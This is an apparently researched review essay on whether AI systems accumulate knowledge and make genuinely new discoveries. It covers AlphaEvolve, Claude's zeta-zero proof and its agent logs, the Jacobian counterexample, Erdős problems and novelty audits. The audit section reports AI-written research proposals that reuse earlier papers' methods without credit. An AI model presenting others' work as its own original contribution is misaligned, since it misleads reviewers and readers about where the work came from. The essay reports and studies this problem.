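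Dai and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Eight evolved models covered about 10 percentage points more than one much larger model. This comparison favours the group, because it gets eight attempts at each question and the large model gets one. A fairer control gives one ordinary model eight attempts. Averaged over four model families, the evolved models covered about 2 points more than this control, though in one family they covered about 1 point less. The average gain is small, but it indicates transfer from the tasks AC/DC wrote for itself, because the system never trained on the benchmarks.

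The changing tasks seem to matter, since coverage with eight models was 3.6 points higher than when the models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks. This gain is consistent with improvements in models and tasks building on each other, but an archive of varied tasks could help even if no improvement led to another. Unlike TTT-Discover, AC/DC also leaves behind complete models that anyone can use on later problems.

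People judged the tasks only afterwards, when three expert reviewers rated a sample of 47 generated tasks alongside 49 from standard benchmarks. They considered about 98% of the generated tasks correct. They rated 69% as unlike standard benchmark questions, compared with 10% of the benchmark tasks, and 38% as creative, compared with 6%. The judge model's assessments of novelty therefore agree with people's to some extent, but many of the tasks it accepted did not seem creative to the reviewers.

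Dai and colleagues report promising signs that new tasks and models kept appearing throughout their runs, but say much longer runs are needed to find out whether this continues. They also give reasons to expect a plateau. The scientist never improves, so its limits restrict the tasks. Merging mostly recombines knowledge already in the starting models, which they say limits the skills that can emerge. They suggest letting the evolved models take over as the scientist and training them on what they discover. Counting accepted tasks would be a poor way to tell whether such changes worked, because a lenient judge could keep the archive growing with minor variations. Having people rate early and late tasks without knowing which were which would be more informative.

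## Discoveries in mathematics and where their ideas came from

We can trace which earlier work a mathematical discovery used, what people supplied, and whether anyone built on it afterwards. But each search ran only once, so we can't tell what would have happened without a particular ingredient. These histories are most informative when the discoverers also reported their failures or published their logs.

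### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao and his co-authors Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Unusually, they set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly.

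In most of these searches, each candidate was a program that looks for a mathematical object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. The evaluator started each program from the best object found so far and measured how much the program improved it. Early programs tended to make large changes to a crude object, and later ones made fine adjustments. The final record therefore often came from several programs, each of which depended on the results of those before it. These searches clearly reused earlier results, but each program passed on only an object, with no explanation of why it was good.

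Some knowledge also carried over between related problems. Results improved significantly when one search covered a whole family of problems, such as arranging different numbers of points in different dimensions, because a method that suited one case was a good starting point for others. But when Georgiev and colleagues wanted a formula that worked for every size, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve only its earlier solutions for small sizes than by including those for larger sizes.

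People did much of the learning between separate searches. The four mathematicians found that they got better at prompting with practice, and that experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts.

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how close a new result can be to old ones. Take the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. Three coordinates give a space of p³ points, and a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

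p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, or 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms and a less precise remainder. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer could check.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set matched one from a published paper except on a three-dimensional part of the space, where the two were still similar. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper. The result doesn't show whether the language model reproduced the construction from its training data or derived it independently.

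The related Nikodym problem concerns sets for which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction in three dimensions that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and obtained a better bound than any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper on this result. Another AlphaEvolve construction, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a second paper by Tao. In both cases, a machine's result helped people make a later discovery.

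A small experiment on Nikodym sets suggests that a hint can make a large difference. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to construct Nikodym sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constants, that is about 94,000 points instead of 1.03 million. When the researchers told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, it immediately found sets that left out a number of points of that order, and it eventually matched the known result. The hint evidently led the model to keep searching with techniques it already had.

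Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where the difficulty is the time it takes to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This is strong testimony for static reuse, since they saw the failures as well as the successes.

### A new bound for the Riemann zeta function

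The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of its nontrivial zeros, the points that matter for the primes, lie on a vertical line, the critical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for a growing share of the zeros. Levinson reached one third in 1974, Conrey passed two fifths in 1989, and Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler reached 5/12, or about 41.6%, in 2020.

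Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share to 67.2%. The result is especially informative because Anthropic published a long record of how the model reached it.

The proof draws on three lines of earlier work.

- In 1973 Hugh Montgomery used the primes to calculate a statistic about pairs of zeros. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, he deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they are not repeated roots.
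- Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use Montgomery's techniques without assuming the hypothesis.
- In 2000 Enrico Bombieri studied a formula of André Weil's that one can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. He observed that zeros off the line give it negative directions, which are explained below.

The target had also been published already. *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025) showed that removing the hypothesis from Montgomery's proof would prove that two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. The obstacle was that Montgomery's argument requires every zero to make a positive contribution, and zeros off the line may not.

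Claude's proof gets around this by counting. Applied to a suitable finite set of functions, Weil's formula becomes a matrix, and each positive eigenvalue of the matrix is a "positive direction". A zero on the line adds at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair adds at most one positive direction and one negative direction. Suppose a stretch of the strip contains N zeros, with s on the line and p pairs off it. Leaving aside repeated zeros and small errors, N = s + 2p, and the number of positive directions n is at most s + p. Therefore

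s ≥ 2n − N.

Calculations with the primes show that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the number of positive directions, n, is then at least N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4. A zero on the line and a pair off it can each supply at most one positive direction, so at least half of the zeros must be on the line. With 100 zeros, for example, there must be at least 75 positive directions. Fifty zeros on the line and 25 pairs could supply them, but 40 zeros on the line and 30 pairs could supply only 70.

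A sharper inequality raises one half to two thirds. Split the matrix into a part P from zeros on the line and a part Q from the others. If P has rank r and Q has at most b positive directions, then

r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the whole matrix. Since tr P + tr Q is about N, tr P + 2b is at most about N, and the last term is about 4N/3, r is at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3. The rank can't exceed the number of distinct zeros on the line, so at least two thirds of the zeros are there. A different choice of functions, which Montgomery and Taylor had introduced in the 1970s, lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275 and gives the final 67.25%.

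The inequality has a short proof that relies mainly on the fact that squares are never negative. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude (2026) credits the earlier work and presents the new step as using the rank and the positive directions together with Montgomery's calculation.

### What the failed attempts contributed

The search began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, which lasted about a day and a half, one copy of the model coordinated about 60 sub-agents, separate copies that each received a written brief and returned a report. Results were evaluated by numerical tests and by sub-agents told to find errors, rather than in a scored loop like AlphaEvolve's.

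The fullest account of these sessions is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs. The logs record what each agent read and wrote but not the model's private reasoning, so they do not always show what prompted an idea.

The first session produced a file of 106 ideas that had passed the session's own checks. The coordinator judged that none was a partial proof, and afterwards used the file only as a list of ideas not to repeat. According to Anthropic's account, nothing in the final arguments traces to that session. However, several entries described a condition on Weil's formula in terms of the signs in a finite matrix, which resembles the later idea, and the logs don't show whether reading them helped.

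The second session is different. The account sorts its 60 launches by what they turned out to be for.

| Purpose | Sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Found the two main arguments | 2 |
| Attempted progress on the hypothesis, with no use in the result | 30 |
| Helped the paper, but not as steps of the main proof | 6 |
| Produced other results or tools | 7 |
| Checked claims | 13 |
| Wrote the paper or reviewed the literature | 2 |

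The successful line of work began with a failure. An agent called R4 tried to construct an object that would have implied the hypothesis. It reported that the construction failed because a related matrix had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues. The coordinator did nothing with this result for twelve hours. After Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", the coordinator proposed using the obstacle, reasoning that if each pair of zeros off the line produces a negative direction, a limit on negative directions would limit the number of such pairs.

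The coordinator gave this idea to another agent, E2. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces E2's record with notes. E2 concluded that R4 had studied the wrong matrix. The correct matrix had no negative eigenvalues in any range E2 could compute, so the proposed method could prove nothing. But one of E2's test programs also estimated the number of positive eigenvalues. A little over an hour after writing that program, E2 set out the argument that gives one half.

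R4's failure therefore led to the discovery through a mistaken reading of its own numbers, which directed attention to the signs of eigenvalues but didn't supply the argument. According to the notes, nothing E2 had read from earlier agents mentioned Montgomery, pair correlation or the rule about signs that the proof uses. E2 had no internet access and recalled these from training. A checking agent later recognised the calculation with primes as the published theorem of Baluyot and colleagues. Anthropic's announcement describes the discovery as combining the work of Baluyot and colleagues with Bombieri's. This fairly describes the finished proof, but not the order in which the model found its parts.

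The announcement also credits 13 sub-agents with contributing ideas to the two that found the main arguments. These are presumably the six and the seven in the table. According to the more detailed account, E2 read reports from only three of the 13 and used nothing specific from one of those. The failures therefore contributed something, but much less than the announcement's count suggests.

The step from one half to two thirds is better evidence of accumulation. E2 had written that this method could not get past one half without new information about primes or a new source of positivity. The next morning Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔". Another agent, E2-pairs, read E2's report and the checkers' comments, kept the whole calculation with primes, and replaced the Cauchy–Schwarz step with the sharper inequality. Most of its argument was work the system had produced the night before. One of the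 checkers had contributed to that work by finding a gap in E2's proof and suggesting the repair. But the stored notes also contained E2's mistaken claim about the limit, which might have ended the work if Sumner had not asked for more.

No one has run E2-pairs without E2's files, so it is unknown how much those files helped. Goldston and Suriajaya had already published the two-thirds target and identified the obstacle, so an agent that started from their paper might have found the inequality directly.

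Sumner's mathematical contribution was small. He suggested starting points for three early approaches, all of which failed. His persistence probably mattered more, because the coordinator repeatedly doubted that it could make progress. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, rederived the argument and placed it in context, and Eric Easley directed the production of a computer-checked version.

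Outside experts thought well of the result. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one. He saw no way for these approaches to reach the hypothesis itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it.

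The method extended immediately to a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which is a form of transfer. But according to Claude, methods that use the same range of information about pairs of zeros can't get beyond about 68.2%, so this discovery did not provide a way to keep improving the bound.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 an AI model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. A polynomial map takes a point and calculates each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and its inverse is (x, y) → (x − y², y).

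According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. An equivalent form of it sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

u = x − 3x²y − x³z

v = y + 3xz + 24xy² + 12x²yz + 36x²y³ + 12x³y²z

w = z + 8y² + 6xyz + 28xy³ + 12x²y²z + 24x²y⁴ + 8x³y³z.

The determinant is 1 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/8), (1, −3/4, 13/4) and (−1, 3/4, 13/4) to the same point, (0, 0, −1/8). The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false.

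Checking the counterexample takes minutes of algebra. Others had verified it by the following morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

The map's origin is much less clear than its correctness. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Anthropic adds that the prompt included encouragement similar to Sumner's. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result had taken more than a one-line prompt and that such a search requires real insight.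 For judging whether knowledge accumulates, it matters whose insight it was, but the map's polynomials would be the same whether the model had followed a plan of Alpöge's, combined known constructions, or learned from a series of near misses.

Mathematicians soon began to study the counterexample, and *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) appeared on the blog What's new within two days. Such work can turn a counterexample into a method that others can use, even if the system that found it retained nothing from the search.

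### Why a list of successes is weak evidence

The number of AI discoveries grew quickly in 2026. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's internal Astra model. They include a disproof of a conjecture of Alain Connes and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, meaning that some infinite groups can't be approximated by finite permutations in a certain sense. The list is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from, so it adds little on whether one result helped with the next.

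A list of successes would look much the same whether or not the system accumulated knowledge. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 open problems with a model that learns nothing between them and has a 2% chance of solving each. It should solve about two. If the laboratory publishes only its successes, readers can't distinguish this model from one that improves with each problem. They would need to see every attempt in order, with some measure of each problem's difficulty. Georgiev and colleagues come closest to providing such a record with their 67 problems, but they list them in no particular order, and any improvement in the system would be hard to separate from their own growing skill at prompting it.

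### The objection that this is only recombination

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that the models only rearrange what people already knew. Georgiev and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaEvolve's best constructions, and the zeta proof consists largely of known parts.

Human mathematicians also build proofs from known parts. The improvements from one third to 5/12 between 1974 and 2020 refined a technique of Levinson's, and they still count as new mathematics. Claude's proof does not use that technique at all, so in that respect it differs more from the previous record than those improvements differ from one another. If reusing work by Montgomery, Weil and Bombieri disqualified the proof as new, most published mathematics would be disqualified too.

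A more useful test is how hard the combination is to find once the parts are available. Researchers could give many fresh copies of the model the papers published before 2026, including Goldston and Suriajaya's, and ask them to remove the obstacle. If most copies found the inequality in an hour, the combination would be routine for that model, and the 60 sub-agents would have used much more compute than necessary. If almost none did, the search must have contributed something, and giving some copies R4's and E2's reports would show which parts of the search's history helped. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym experiment is a small version of this test, in which a single fact about what was possible made most of the difference. "Push it to ⅔" may have worked in a similar way.

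Another test is whether later proofs use the new step. Such use takes time to appear, and it depends on how many people work on related problems as well as on how original the step is. The Nikodym construction passes this test, since Tao's paper developed from it.

Neither test requires the parts to be new, and neither does accumulation. A system accumulates knowledge if it made some of the parts it combines. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set gives no sign of this, because nearly all of it matches a construction people had already published. E2-pairs is a better candidate, because its proof builds on one that another copy of the model had written the night before.

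## Tests of whether a result is new

The doubt about whether AlphaEvolve derived its four-dimensional Kakeya set or reproduced it from text it was trained on applies to most claims that a model's result is new. Developers train models on enormous collections of text and disclose little about their contents, so outsiders can't check whether a result was in the training data. Even a search of all the text could miss an old idea stated in different words.

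"New" can also mean three different things. A result is new to the model if nothing in its training data or prompt states it, new to the literature if nobody has published it, and new to a field's experts if they don't know of it. A proof in a forgotten paper may be new to every living expert but not to the literature. If a model trained only on texts from before 1911 arrived at general relativity, the theory would be new only to the model. Newness to the model matters most for ruling out recall, the simplest form of static reuse, but it is the hardest of the three to check from outside.

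### Erdős problems and forgotten papers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had answers.

In October 2025 ChatGPT pointed the mathematician Mehtab Sawhney to a published solution of a problem listed as open on Bloom's site of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more and partial solutions to 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". In a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation"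 because GPT-5 had found existing references. On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. But according to Scientific American, ChatGPT told Sawhney that there was a reference, so the false claim came from the announcement, not the model's answer.

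The same mistake can happen when a model does write a proof. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model, believing it to be the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The people following the problem had not known about that result, and nobody established whether the model had learned the answer from the old paper.

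Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 to solve problem 728, a question about divisibility. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing, but that no search can rule one out. An empty search makes a claim of novelty more likely to be true, by an amount that depends on how good the searcher is, but a single earlier solution would be enough to refute it.

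Larger audits show roughly how often apparent discoveries turn out to be old. A team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that four of the 13 solutions were new and nine already existed but had been forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the counts as five and eight for what appears to be the same audit.

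Mathematicians also record AI work on the problems on a public page that Terence Tao started. *From Solvers to Research* counts the page's entries through June 2026. Among the cases in which people played no significant part, at least 57 had no known comparable earlier work, 24 had comparable work that someone found afterwards, and 37 had comparable work that people knew of from the start. So about 30% of the 81 cases that looked new at first had comparable earlier work. The true share is probably higher, because people may still find such work for some of the 57. But comparable work need not contain the same result, and the volunteers who keep the record must use judgment to categorize cases.

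For the unit distance problem, experts' earlier beliefs are further evidence that the result is new. The problem is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed the answer that Erdős conjectured in 1946, until an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. The construction used algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to this problem before, and nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Experts are much less likely to have overlooked a published counterexample here than for an obscure problem, because it would have overturned a famous conjecture.

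### Blind ratings of research ideas

Many research ideas can't be checked against a known solution, so researchers often ask experts to rate their novelty. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) build on the largest such study, which they published in 2024. In that study, 79 reviewers rated ideas from 49 language-processing researchers and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The system fetched related papers, wrote about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated its ideas significantly more novel than the human ones.

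In the follow-up, Si and colleagues tested whether this advantage would last once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 ideas, 24 from the system and 19 from people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

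| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance.

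The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea can't make it less new, and the researchers had changed only details of the experiments, not the proposed methods. Reviewers may have seen an idea's resemblance to earlier work more easily in a full paper, or weak results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. Either way, the scores evidently depended on more than how the idea compared with the literature.

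The study covers only ideas for prompting language models, generated by a model that is very old by late 2026. The system had no evaluator to test its ideas. Si and colleagues suggest feeding experimental results back into the next round of ideas, which would make the system a form of LLM-based search.

### Experts who look for the source

Reviewers who expect honest work may not search hard for its origins. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for it. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers.

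Gupta and Pruthi had 50 documents scored from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that the document had combined large parts of two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to confirm each case. These researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total was 18, or 36%, when cases whose authors could not be reached were included. Only two documents received a 1.

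One of the examples published by Si and colleagues was a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The experts matched it part by part to a 2023 paper that called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix, and that paper's authors agreed. The reviewers in the 2024 study had missed the connection.

The instruction to presume plagiarism may have raised the scores. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. More seriously, nobody ran the same search on human proposals. Much human research also recombines two or three earlier papers, so without that comparison the 24% figure can't show that models borrow more than people do.

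The audit also can't show where the overlap came from. The system that wrote the 36 proposals retrieved papers first, so it may have taken a method from its prompt rather than from its training data. It may also have arrived at the same method independently. These explanations imply very different things about the model, but the proposal would get the same score in each case.

### Automated novelty scores

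Expert searches are slow, so many systems use a language model to judge novelty. Gupta and Pruthi tested how well this works on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had written by disguising published papers. The table shows how many the models detected.

| What the judge had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
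| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The judges usually recognised the copying when they had the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o's score from memory was higher, probably because it had written the disguised versions. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals they checked. Since every proposal was plagiarised, the test does not measure false alarms, and a judge that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%.

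These detection rates determine how much reassurance an automated check can give. Suppose half of all proposals are copied from a hidden source, and the check catches 68.5% of the copies and never flags an original proposal. Among 200 proposals, it would pass all 100 original ones and 31 or 32 copies, so about 24% of those that passed would be copies. Real proposals are probably harder to check than the ones used to measure these rates, because GPT-4o based each of those on a single paper. The check built into Si and colleagues' system discarded only about 1% of its proposals.

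*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do. Scores based on distance, such as the distance between a candidate and its nearest predecessor in a search, can show that a program differs from the others in the archive, but the program may still be a textbook method.

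### Models trained only on older texts

If a model is trained only on texts written before a certain date, any result first discovered after that date must be new to it, even if the result is well known today. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have built models that could be tested this way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives the sizes of two of them, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM.

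| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) suggest testing their model, talkie, on inventions such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. They report no rediscovery of either, but they tested whether models trained on texts from before 1931 could learn to program. They showed the models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The successes were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter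 forward five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model had never read about digital computers, so it can't have remembered the answer, but nearly all of the program was already in its prompt.

A model might fail the relativity test because it had learned too little physics, so a failure would not show whether larger models can make discoveries. These models are tiny by current standards, and far less text survives from before 1911 than is on the web. Levine and colleagues also found that conventional machine transcription of old pages cut learning efficiency to 30% of what human transcription allowed.

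### Checking for leaks from the future

A success would be convincing only if the training data contained no later text. Such text can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The tools used to prepare the data can also introduce modern information. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription models sometimes insert modern facts, and they used two Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

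*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduced TypewriterLM, describes a more systematic check that tests the model on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer indicates knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff and a leak if it happened later.

Another check measures a model's surprise at descriptions of events from each year. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found that surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, rather than jumping at the cutoff as one might expect. Its model was trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, but the court chronicles among them stop at 1820 because officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. The rise doesn't prove that the cutoff held, because surprise also rose in a comparison model whose training data included one of the later histories used in the test.

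All these checks measure a model's general knowledge of later times. A model could pass them even if its training texts included a footnote that reveals the discovery in question, so the builders would also need to search those texts for the discovery.

GPT-1900 shows that a few years' difference in the training cutoff can matter. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes its project, Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. But according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, on which the project's physics reasoning models are built, describes further training on physics texts from before 1905. Neither set of data would reveal general relativity. But Max Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900, so the training data could include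 the idea, and the model's "discovery" of quantum theory would prove little.

### Later results as targets for current models

A cheaper method is to test an existing model on results published after its training data end. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with a pool of 30 papers. It found that research agents did worse on papers published after their models' cutoffs, and concluded that the agents falter on truly novel problems. But the later papers may also be harder, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates. *IdeaScientist* (2026) checked for leaks by giving each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asking what the papers said. It acknowledges that the models may still have known some of its target papers.

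*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a known theorem from a model, along with everything that would reveal it, and testing whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms. This test would not require waiting for new results. Either outcome could be ambiguous, since the model might succeed because traces of the theorem remained, or fail because the deletion had also damaged its general ability to reason.

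Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, provide the clearest case of models recovering later results. They trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target from after the model's knowledge cutoff. This test is strict, because a different formula that worked equally well would count as a failure.

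They found that models made more such discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The explanation comes from a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more still to see. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many other true facts are probably missing from it, and a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements it has never seen.

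Most unseen statements are false, so Uzunoglu and colleagues define a frontier of plausible ones, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Let μ be the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on N documents, the expected probability that an output is a discovery is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

β(μ + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)).

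With a million documents, μ = 0.3, β = 0.25 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 7.6%. Under the theory, if plausible statements have a 10% to 25% chance of being true, the model should produce three to nine plausible falsehoods for every discovery. Showing that an output is absent from the training data is therefore not enough to establish a discovery, because most such outputs are wrong.

### What a stronger test would combine

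A stronger test could use a model trained on searchable texts from before a fixed date. Its developers would search those texts for each target result, including versions in other words or notation. They would then give the model some problems that people solved after that date and some that remain open, and check each answer with a proof checker or an experiment.

For the open problems, experts would search for earlier sources, as they did for Gupta and Pruthi, but with recent human results mixed in. An editor would first have to put all the results into the same style, because experts might otherwise guess which came from the AI. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple classifier could tell AI-written titles from human ones 94.2% of the time. The organisers could also plant some results whose obscure sources they already know. If the experts found 90% of those sources, their failure to find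 a source for another result would be much stronger evidence that it was new than if they had found half.

A system that began every problem with the same weights and an empty memory could pass this test without accumulating anything. The models that Uzunoglu and colleagues tested used patterns learned in training to produce results absent from their training data.

A system can accumulate knowledge that isn't new. For example, it might prove a lemma that Erdős published in 1977, store it, and use it to solve the next ten problems in half as many attempts.

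Within weeks of the unit distance result, mathematicians had improved substantially on the model's construction. A group of four that included Bloom then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The model's result helped people reach these later ones, but this doesn't show whether the model itself could build on its proof.

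## Tests of whether a result brings understanding

A result can be new and correct even if nobody can explain why it holds. It is then unclear whether the system that found it understands it, whether people understand more because of it, and whether either kind of understanding helps with later discoveries. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, a mathematician might notice a useful pattern in a record packing that the search stored only as code.

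Accumulation depends most on whether understanding helps later, since someone who knows why a packing works can tell which other problems the idea suits.

### Criteria for scientific understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosophy of science and dozens of scientists' anecdotes to distinguish three roles for an AI system. As a computational microscope, it shows people what they could not otherwise observe or calculate. As a resource of inspiration, it produces a surprising result that people then explain. AlphaEvolve played this role when its Nikodym construction led to Tao's paper. As an agent of understanding, it would reach the explanation itself, but Krenn and colleagues wrote that no such system existed at the time.

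Under one proposal, an agent of understanding must recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without calculating them exactly, and must be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. In the proposed test, a teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

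In 2024, Barman and colleagues proposed a test that needs no student. It uses increasingly difficult questions, first about facts, then about explanations, and finally about what would happen if things were different. For the Earth's orbit, the questions might be how long a year lasts, why the Earth keeps circling the Sun, and what would happen if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled.

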